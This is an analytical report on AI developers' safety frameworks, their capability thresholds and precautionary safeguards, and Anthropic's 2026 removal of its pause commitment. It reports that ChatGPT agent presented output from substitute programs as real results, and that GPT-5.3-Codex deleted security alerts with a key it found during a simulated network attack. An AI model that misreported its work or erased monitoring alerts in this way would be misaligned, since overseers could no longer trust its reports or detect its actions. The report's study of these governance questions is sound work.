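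"Effective compute" measures progress by combining the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. If a better method lets a developer get the same model with half the computing power, using that method with the original amount of computing power doubles the effective compute.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
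| When development must stop | An alarm sounds and security is not ready | Risk with safeguards is Critical | A hold is one possible response to an alarm |
| What a forecast does | Informs executives and the board | Starts the work on safeguards and can stop training | Informs preparations, in later versions |
| How often tests recur | Every 4× in effective compute, and every 3 months | Every 2× in effective compute, or after a major breakthrough | Every 6× in effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning |
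| Numerical safety margin | 6× | None | 6× |

All three companies expected to revise these texts, and they did. In February 2025, OpenAI still described its two score limits as current in a progress report on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). Later that year, it replaced the four risk levels with the two thresholds now in use, High and Critical (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). The revised framework no longer covered persuasion.

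The revision also lowered the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under the 2023 version, a model met the first condition if it could find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects. The 2025 version requires this only for many well-defended critical systems.

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), this version added the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with those of its developers.

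### The Seoul commitments

Governments helped to spread the practice. On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also commits the companies "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below a threshold.

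The commitments are voluntary, and each company defines its own thresholds, so a company that sets them high enough may never have to stop. Companies agree to monitor how close their models are to a threshold, but not to restrict a model just because it is getting close. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the agreement and said that regulation would have to accompany it.

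Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to twenty. All twelve companies with frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* are signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six other signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The agreement probably led some companies to write frameworks they would not otherwise have written, since nine of the twelve frameworks appeared after the summit. But a third of the signatories could miss the deadline by months without penalty under the agreement.

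### How the safety margin works

Anthropic needed a safety margin because a developer can't test a model continuously. Serious tests may take weeks, and the model may improve during that time. The company therefore designed its tests to trigger a warning at about one sixth of the effective compute at which it expected a model to become dangerous. It would repeat the tests each time effective compute grew fourfold.

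Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute.

1. The alarm level is one sixth of 600, or 100 units.
2. In the worst case, the developer tests a model at 99 units. It falls just short of the alarm, so training continues.
3. The next test is due when effective compute has grown fourfold, to 396 units.
4. This test raises the alarm, and the developer pauses training if safeguards are not ready.

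The model has reached 396 of the 600 units, or 66% of the dangerous level. This share approaches two thirds as the first test gets closer to 100 units. A model can therefore reach about two thirds of the dangerous level before a test triggers a warning. Its effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it becomes dangerous.

That remaining growth gives the developer time to finish the second round of tests. If a training run accumulates effective compute at a steady rate and takes 40 days to reach 396 units, it will reach 600 about 20 days later. Tests that take two weeks would finish in time, but tests that take four weeks would not unless training paused.

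More generally, the share of the dangerous level that a model can reach by its next test equals the test interval divided by the margin. For Anthropic this was 4/6. For OpenAI it would have been 2/6 if the company had combined a sixfold margin with its twofold interval. For Google DeepMind it was 6/6, so a model just below the alarm at one test could be just below the dangerous level at the next, leaving no time to complete the tests or respond. Google DeepMind could avoid this only by using more sensitive tests than it had promised or by testing more often.

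The calculation also assumes that testers bring out everything a model can do. If they use poor prompts or tools, a model may perform as though it had only half its effective compute. The alarm will then sound at 200 units instead of 100. A model tested at 199 raises no alarm, and by the next test, at 796, it is well past the dangerous level. In the worst case, Anthropic's margin covers an error of at most 1.5 times, and only if testing takes no time.

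The one-sixth point is also hard to locate, because nobody knows in advance how much effective compute will make a model dangerous, and the tests measure performance on tasks rather than compute. The company has to choose a score that it thinks a model would achieve with one sixth of that compute. If ability in some area rises suddenly as models grow, even a good score on the last test may do little to predict the next one.

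Anthropic's test for self-copying models shows how much judgement it takes to set such an alarm. The company listed five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. One was to set up a fake version of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks set off the alarm. The test was sensitive, because a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten has about a 65% chance of passing a given task. Anthropic said it chose the 50% mark to create the safety margin, but version 1.0 offers no calculation linking that mark to a sixfold difference in effective compute.

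### What Anthropic found in its first review

In October 2024 Anthropic announced a major revision of its policy, along with a review of how well it had followed the first version. It admitted that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, and that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. In some tests it had also left out standard techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, that might have improved performance slightly.

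Anthropic concluded that these failures had not made its models much less safe, because the models were still far from the thresholds. That is easy to accept for the late tests, since three days is a small part of a three-month interval. The missing margin is more serious because, without it, the company had no basis in that domain for assuming that its tests would flag a model well before the model became dangerous. Weak testing techniques add to the problem by delaying that warning. Anthropic disclosed these failures itself, and version 1.0 had not required an outside audit that might have found others.

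Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold interval for effective compute but lengthened the interval for testing improvements made after training from three months to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often when they could have been improving the tests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post on LessWrong, calls the new rule weaker. Both points have merit, since better tests reduce the risk of noticing too late that a model has crossed a threshold, but a longer interval gives staff and outsiders more time to find prompts and tools that make an existing model more capable.

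A commenter on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out another lapse. Anthropic had promised to publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures once the research organisation RAND finished a report on protecting model weights. RAND published the report in May 2024, but Anthropic had not published the list by the time it revised the policy.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause in February 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by that July, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

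## Safeguards applied before a threshold was confirmed, 2025

The first frameworks assumed that a developer could show that a model was still well short of danger. By early 2025, this was becoming difficult in biology. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February, it judged the model far enough below its weapons threshold to need only ASL-2 safeguards. But the model had improved on tests related to biological weapons, and the company expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that, after the launch, the company decided to apply ASL-3 safeguards to its next leading model even if it had not determined that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards working before any model required them and expected to find faults in them.

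A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic uses two kinds of test for this. A dangerous model should pass the rule-out tests, so a poor result shows that a model is below the threshold. Rule-in tests are harder and usually involve human participants, and passing one shows that a model has crossed the threshold. A model that does well on the rule-out tests but has not passed a rule-in test could be above or below the threshold.

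Anthropic's existing policy, as the company summarised it at the time, required stricter safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The policy also let Anthropic apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed. The decision to apply ASL-3 was therefore voluntary at first and based on a forecast, but by May the test results would probably have made it mandatory.

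### The evidence on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on 22 May 2025. The most direct evidence about them came from a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. In the trial, described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps.

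The control group scored 25% on average. People with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times the control group's score. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of at least 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would add significant risk.

Opus 4 was under the lower bar, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out the danger. The margins of error support that judgement. Both averages were uncertain by 13 percentage points, so the uplift could have been as low as 1.3 times or as high as 6.3 times at the extremes. The 5-times bar was also a poor fit for this trial, because the control group averaged 25% and even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as high.

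| Test | Bars set by Anthropic | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×; significant added risk from 5× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Virology task 1, done by the model as an agent | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2, done by the model as an agent | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | Concern from 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

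The tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 passed the rule-in mark on one virology task, but it did slightly worse on the weapons questions than Sonnet 3.7, which had beaten the experts on 18 of them. Anthropic considered those scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made critical errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. Every participant in the planning trial also made critical errors.

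Under Anthropic's published cutoffs, both of Sonnet 4's virology scores also called for further evaluation. Anthropic kept the model at ASL-2 because its uplift was smaller and the Deloitte specialists found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. Applying the "cannot rule out" standard therefore required staff to judge how much doubt was enough, and they decided differently for two models released on the same day.

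More tests of this kind might not have removed the doubt. Anthropic did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with book knowledge. Most of the experts it surveyed thought such skill was important, but some thought others overrated it as a barrier. The company also did not know how much a better plan on paper improves the chance of making a weapon, and relied on a probabilistic model to estimate this.

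### What Anthropic switched on

Anthropic focused its new protections against misuse on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its protections on many different questions. It did not try to block every isolated fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin, because its advisers thought that a model would help a would-be attacker mainly through long projects with many exchanges.

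The main protection is a set of separate language models, called classifiers, that read requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Slower systems review conversations afterwards. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find a universal jailbreak, and it planned to fix such gaps within days or weeks. Vetted organisations can get exemptions for legitimate research.

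To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Staff who want access to the weights must give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which makes use of the fact that the files are very large. If a model took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy it, which gives the company time to notice. (These figures are only an illustration, and Anthropic called its own limits preliminary.)

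Anthropic released Opus 4 because its policy allowed the release of a dangerous model once adequate safeguards were in place. It had to judge that its ASL-3 protections were adequate and that the model did not need ASL-4, the next level up. It was confident that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 because the model could not consistently complete the harder biology tasks designed for that level. The case for the new safeguards was weaker. Anthropic wrote that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect", and outside testers had already found a few jailbreaks that might have worked, though the company said it knew how to fix them.

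The decision was provisional. If further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic could remove the protections.

### Which employees the security standard covers

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic amended a footnote in its policy to reduce the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must protect the model weights against. The standard covers most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and the company's employees. Before the amendment, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

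The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends on access, not skill. It covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still requires robust protection against other employees.

Critics objected that Anthropic had loosened the standard just before it had to meet it. They also objected that the exclusion was too broad. Many engineers and researchers at an AI company work with systems that run its models, so the footnote could exclude much of the technical staff, the people best placed to steal the weights.

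Anthropic calls the amendment a "minor revision". The two-person rule does constrain employees with access, and the company promised to strengthen its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher levels. But under the footnote, ASL-3 does not require those protections to be good enough to stop such an employee. The policy excludes state attackers because Anthropic expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to what a state's weapons programme can already do. That reason does not apply to employees, because one who leaked the weights would make the model available to novices, whom the standard is meant to keep from using it for weapons. The critics' argument is stronger, although nobody outside the company can tell how many employees the exclusion covers.

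### ChatGPT agent and the problem of small steps

OpenAI reached the same position that summer. On 18 June, its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) forecast that its coming models would reach High, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI had already applied early versions of its safeguards to models it rated below High, such as o3, which let it find problems in the filters and in the work of its human reviewers. It warned that a High rating could mean delaying a release, limiting who could use a model or turning off some features.

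A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for the user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent met the definition of High but treated it as High anyway. It reasoned that earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High and the agent was a little better. If a developer clears each model because it is only slightly more capable than the last, its models can eventually cross a threshold without any single release causing concern.

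The test results were as mixed as Anthropic's:

- On questions about fixing virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%.
- On questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%.
- On ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.
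- Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with the agent thought that it could greatly help people with laboratory experience. They also found wrong details that could set back a semi-experienced user by months.

The tests were difficult to run. While the biosecurity organisation SecureBio was testing the agent, the agent began answering after a few seconds of reasoning instead of working through long chains of searches. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. In another task, the agent could not run biological design software, so it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the real results.

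An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such safeguards, even though the company could not be sure it needed them. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, praised the rating as a model for other developers. But OpenAI's argument also raises the question of why it kept o3 below High, since o3 was already close to the threshold and matched the agent on several tests. In August, OpenAI applied the same precautionary rating to gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 family.

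### An alarm that Google DeepMind later withdrew

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, which Google DeepMind sets below its Critical Capability Levels. The company responded by adding safeguards and testing more often.

On 1 August 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that does more reasoning. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had enough knowledge of some stages of making weapons to reach the alert threshold in that area too. The company needed more study to determine whether the model had reached the capability level. In the meantime it added filters, monitoring and account bans. Its protection of the model weights already met the standard its framework required.

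According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), further analysis confirmed that Deep Think had not reached the capability level. The company also made the precautionary approach a formal category in the report. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability level, it places the model in this category and applies safeguards accordingly.

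By then Google DeepMind had also changed how it defined the capability level. In August the definition was based on significant help to an attacker with few resources. The version of the framework published in September based it on the additional harm a model could be expected to cause in specific scenarios. Gemini 3 Pro, the company's next leading model, did not trigger the revised alert for weapons, even though it scored higher than Deep Think on some biology questions. The company considers the new measure a better guide to real harm, and it may be, but outsiders can't compare the two results because the tests were different. Google DeepMind still kept the safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro.

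### Weights that nobody can recall

All these precautions depend on the developer keeping the weights on its own servers. Anthropic noted in its ASL-3 standard that it might be difficult or impossible for a model with published weights to pass the required tests of its safeguards. In practice, a developer that could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold would be unable to publish the model's weights.

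OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the release in July to allow more safety tests, explaining that the company could not take the weights back once they were public. To simulate a well-equipped attacker, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to web browsing, and separately trained it to solve hacking challenges. Even after this training, the model performed worse overall than o3 and did not reach the High threshold in either area. In biology, it might have been slightly ahead of other models whose weights were already public.

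This was a more demanding test than removing a model's refusals, because the attackers had OpenAI's own training methods. But it shares a weakness with the rating of ChatGPT agent. The comparison is reassuring only if o3 was below High, and OpenAI had just described its earlier models as close to that level. If someone later finds a better way to bring out a dangerous ability in gpt-oss, OpenAI can't add a safeguard.

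### Why more testing did not settle the matter

In February 2026, Anthropic described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but the tests were too far removed from actual weapons work to show that the models were dangerous. Some of the tests had stopped being informative much earlier. Experts averaged 22.1% on a set of virology questions with images, and even Sonnet 3.7 had scored higher, so a further improvement by Opus 4 did little to show whether it had crossed a threshold.

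Laboratory trials, in which novices carry out harmless procedures similar to the dangerous ones, come closer to answering the real question, but they take much longer than a two-day planning exercise. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind and called the results ambiguous. It added that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it had preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, but those results concerned the previous generation of Gemini. Some novices in the trial had help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the control group had only the internet.

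When a trial is so slow that a stronger model has succeeded the one tested, its results can confirm a danger more easily than they can rule one out. If the old model greatly helps novices in the laboratory, its successor probably does too, but the successor might give a lot of help even if the old model gives little. A precautionary rating therefore tends to pass from each model to the next. OpenAI was still treating its new models as High in biology in February 2026.

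Anthropic had expected that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. But it found that its uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one was a weak argument for others to take precautions. This was one of its reasons for withdrawing its commitment to pause.

### The first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI extended the approach to cybersecurity in December 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could reach the High capability threshold. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the company was preparing to offer stronger abilities to vetted defenders and had not yet decided which abilities to restrict.

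OpenAI still rated some new models below High while planning for a High rating. In November, it rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, below High but expected its models to cross the threshold soon. It reached the same conclusion about GPT-5.2-Codex, which it released about a week after the December announcement.

On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to receive the High safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced ways to break into systems, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It linked each skill to a benchmark and set a "canary threshold" on each. A model had to pass all three before OpenAI would consider it High, but passing did not prove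 that the model was High, because the benchmarks lacked the active defenders and clutter of real networks.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It improved most clearly in simulated attacks on whole networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one scenario it set off too many alarms, found a key left by mistake in a log, used it to delete the alerts and then finished the attack. Consistency, which OpenAI had found too low in GPT-5.2-Codex to rate that model High, changed much less. On the benchmark for that skill, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about three successful attempts out of 102 (34 challenges with three attempts at each).

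Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex could not solve any of its scenarios that required planning a long operation under realistic constraints. OpenAI therefore wrote that it had no definitive evidence of High capability and was applying safeguards because it could not rule it out. Altman was less careful, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

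The restrictions were light. Any logged-in user could use the advanced cyber abilities by default, subject to monitoring. People who used the riskier ones often had to verify their identity to keep access, and OpenAI sent some risky requests to a less capable model.

### What the precautions changed

For Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, Deep Think and GPT-5.3-Codex, developers announced their precautions when they released the models. The precautions affected what people could do with these models and sometimes who could use certain abilities. They may also have delayed some launches, but outsiders can't tell because companies seldom announce planned dates. The clearest delay was to gpt-oss, because OpenAI could not rely on adding safeguards later.

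The developers avoided longer delays partly by starting early. Anthropic had about three months between deciding to prepare ASL-3 and launching Opus 4, and OpenAI had tried out its biology safeguards on weaker models. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate requests, but Anthropic later described the burden on its operations as reasonable. So 2025 was a fairly easy test of the "cannot rule out" standard. A harder test came in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical and slowed its development.

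## Anthropic withdraws its commitment to pause, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it had activated ASL-3. It had found the burden of meeting that standard reasonable, but it doubted that it could meet the next one alone. The existing policy would have required Anthropic to stop training stronger models if it failed to do so, and version 3.0 removed that requirement.

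### What the old policy required

In version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under that version, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would first look for a stopgap that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If no stopgap was good enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any other model that became as capable as the first until it had ASL-3 security.

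Anthropic could resume training once its security was good enough, even if its protections against misuse were not. It expected stopgaps to make the harsher measures rare.

The same rule would have been much more demanding at the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic had not fully defined that level, but it expected the security standard to stop states from stealing the model weights. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, saw no way to reach that standard quickly. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky (2026) explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that meeting the standard by then would have required a pause, potentially of years, or limits on models tight enough to have a similar effect.

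### What Anthropic kept and what it now only recommends

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to all leading developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
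| Helps expert teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Extend equally strong protections to more uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument to a higher standard, probably with security that can stop most state attackers |
| Has the access and ability to sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
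| Greatly speeds up AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, keep full records of AI development, and test the models' behaviour | Protect models against the most capable states and against the company's own insiders |

The old policy had committed Anthropic to results. In the new one, the company's own column mostly lists activities, and only the recommendations describe results. For example, Anthropic recommends that developers at the highest threshold guard against everyone up to the chief executive, but it does not promise to do so itself. In May 2025, it had already excluded employees with access to the weights from the attackers that ASL-3 must stop.

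In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, compare the two policies. They point out that Anthropic weakened its commitment to add stronger safeguards but did not weaken any safeguard it already had. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to carry out its own plan.

Version 3.0 also dropped nuclear and radiological weapons and cyber operations. The old policy had listed cyber operations only as an area for continuing assessment. Anthropic's policy therefore had no cyber threshold when the company restricted access to Claude Mythos that April.

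### Reports and goals in place of a rule

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company describes the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The report covers all public models and any internal model that adds significant risk. It always covers internal models used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. When Anthropic determines that it is using such a model, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of the risks. This improves disclosure about withheld models, because under version 2.2 Anthropic planned to publish its assessments when it released a model.

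The company may argue that its models add little danger because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. If it does, it must compare its safeguards with its rivals' and report what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the company must get the report approved by both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy.

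Outside review is mandatory only when a model has crossed the AI research threshold and the public report omits information that a safety researcher would need. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, but Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, still decide whether to proceed. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic will mostly be "grading its own homework".

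Later versions strengthened some of these checks and weakened others. According to Anthropic's July changelog, version 3.2 let the Trust request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons to fit the threat better. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose every redaction, but the complete report must now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic had relied on its staff to object if the public version was misleading.

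The second new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. In its announcement, Anthropic gave several examples:

- Start unconventional research projects on information security.
- Find a way of attacking its own safeguards that works better than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws.
- Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models.
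- Publish proposals for regulation that becomes stricter as risks grow.

Anthropic will grade its progress in public, but it does not treat the goals as hard commitments. Karnofsky expects the goals to work better than the old requirements because staff can achieve them. He compares this to a runner who goes faster when trying to beat a personal record than when trying to beat the world record. His best example is ASL-3, which led many teams to cooperate on making the models harder to jailbreak. But ASL-4 seemed so remote that staff could only try long shots or continue with ordinary improvements.

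The ASL-3 example supports Karnofsky's point about achievable goals, but it does not show that goals work without a penalty, because staff did that work under a policy that could block a release if they failed. He thinks most of the pressure came from everyone knowing that leadership wanted the goal met, and he calls it an open question whether the Roadmap will be as powerful.

### Anthropic's three reasons

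Anthropic's first reason was that tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, as had happened in biology. The second was that governments had done little, because political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that a company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.

The second reason needs some qualification. Anthropic itself credits California, New York and the European Union with requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that the EU's code of practice lets a company proceed only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. But each company judges this by its own framework, so the code does not solve the problem of a careless rival.

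Anthropic supports its third reason with RAND's finding that SL5, the highest of its security levels, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. This is weaker support than it seems, because the next standard in Anthropic's policy corresponded to SL4, one level lower. Karnofsky's judgement that two years was too short for SL4 is more relevant, though he gives no detailed estimate. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to meet it easily, and it deserves some credit for openly rejecting that option.

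Competition makes all three reasons matter more. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledged in version 3.0 that this situation "has not yet arisen".

### The cost of declaring a threshold reached

Karnofsky also argues that the policy made it harder to assess models honestly. Staff knew that declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the capabilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

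A simple calculation shows how such pressure works. Suppose a company loses C if it declares that its model has crossed the threshold, and loses L, through lawsuits, lost customers and harm to itself, if it fails to declare a real crossing. If p is the probability that the model has crossed, a company that considers only its own losses will declare when pL is greater than C. If L is 100 and C is 5, it declares once p exceeds 5%. If declaring triggers a pause that raises C to 60, it waits until p exceeds 60%. A harsher consequence therefore makes the company demand more evidence before it declares, whereas precautionary activation requires it to act on less.

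This may help explain why precautionary activation worked in 2025. When Anthropic declared that ASL-3 might be necessary, it committed itself to adding filters and improving security, which it could manage.

One remedy is to make the consequences of crossing a threshold milder, as Anthropic did. The company can then be frank about its models, but its frankness has less effect. The other is to let an outside body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The consequences could then stay severe, because that body would not lose anything from a pause.

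Karnofsky's argument favours the first remedy over the second only when combined with his other claims. He thinks a pause by one company would probably do little good, and that nobody has enough experience of outside review to rely on it yet. He adds that a mistaken reviewer could do great damage, because Anthropic could not answer in public without revealing secrets. These are reasons to be cautious about who judges, but they do not make the company a better judge of itself. Anthropic itself recommends that, across the industry, third parties decide which developers' safety arguments "are adequate".

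An outside judge would not remove the pressure entirely. If the company still ran the tests, its staff would know that a high score could stop their work, and they might try less hard to get one. The judge would need access to the model and enough skill to test it. A judge with power over only one company would also leave that company's rivals free to continue.

### Competitor clauses since 2023

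Before version 3.0, a competitor clause allowed a developer to relax its safeguards. Version 3.0 instead lists situations in which Anthropic will strengthen them.

| Policy | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as "a clearly bad actor" about to cause "imminent global catastrophe" | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangers the world | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
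| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI confirms that a rival has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements if this adds little risk, but must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals can show that they have contained the danger | Anthropic will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to contain the danger or match its rivals |

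In 2023, Anthropic refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. Thirteen months later, it allowed itself to take such models into account, on the grounds that its own models would then add little to the danger.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. They say it now starts with weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals are careful or far behind.

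The new policy also no longer requires Anthropic to wait when it doesn't know what its rivals have. Both promises to delay apply only to models past the AI research threshold, and only if Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are close to building such a model, and one rival has poor safeguards. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its rivals are not all careful. Karnofsky describes the present race in roughly this way, and says some companies close behind the leaders would treat another's pause as an opportunity. He thinks the competitor commitments have little upside or downside.

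A third commitment applies more widely. If a rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

On 2 April, in version 3.1, Anthropic added that these commitments do not prevent it from holding back in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It described the change as mostly a clarification, which is accurate because version 3.0 had not prohibited a pause. The addition makes a voluntary pause easier to defend inside the company but gives outsiders little to enforce, because Anthropic can consider a pause and decide against it.

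### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The critics have good evidence that Anthropic presented the pause as a commitment. The original policy contains the words "we commit to pause the scaling". A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, quotes the company's 2023 announcement that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Another calls the change "the breaking of a meaningful promise" and says people had made career decisions because of that promise.

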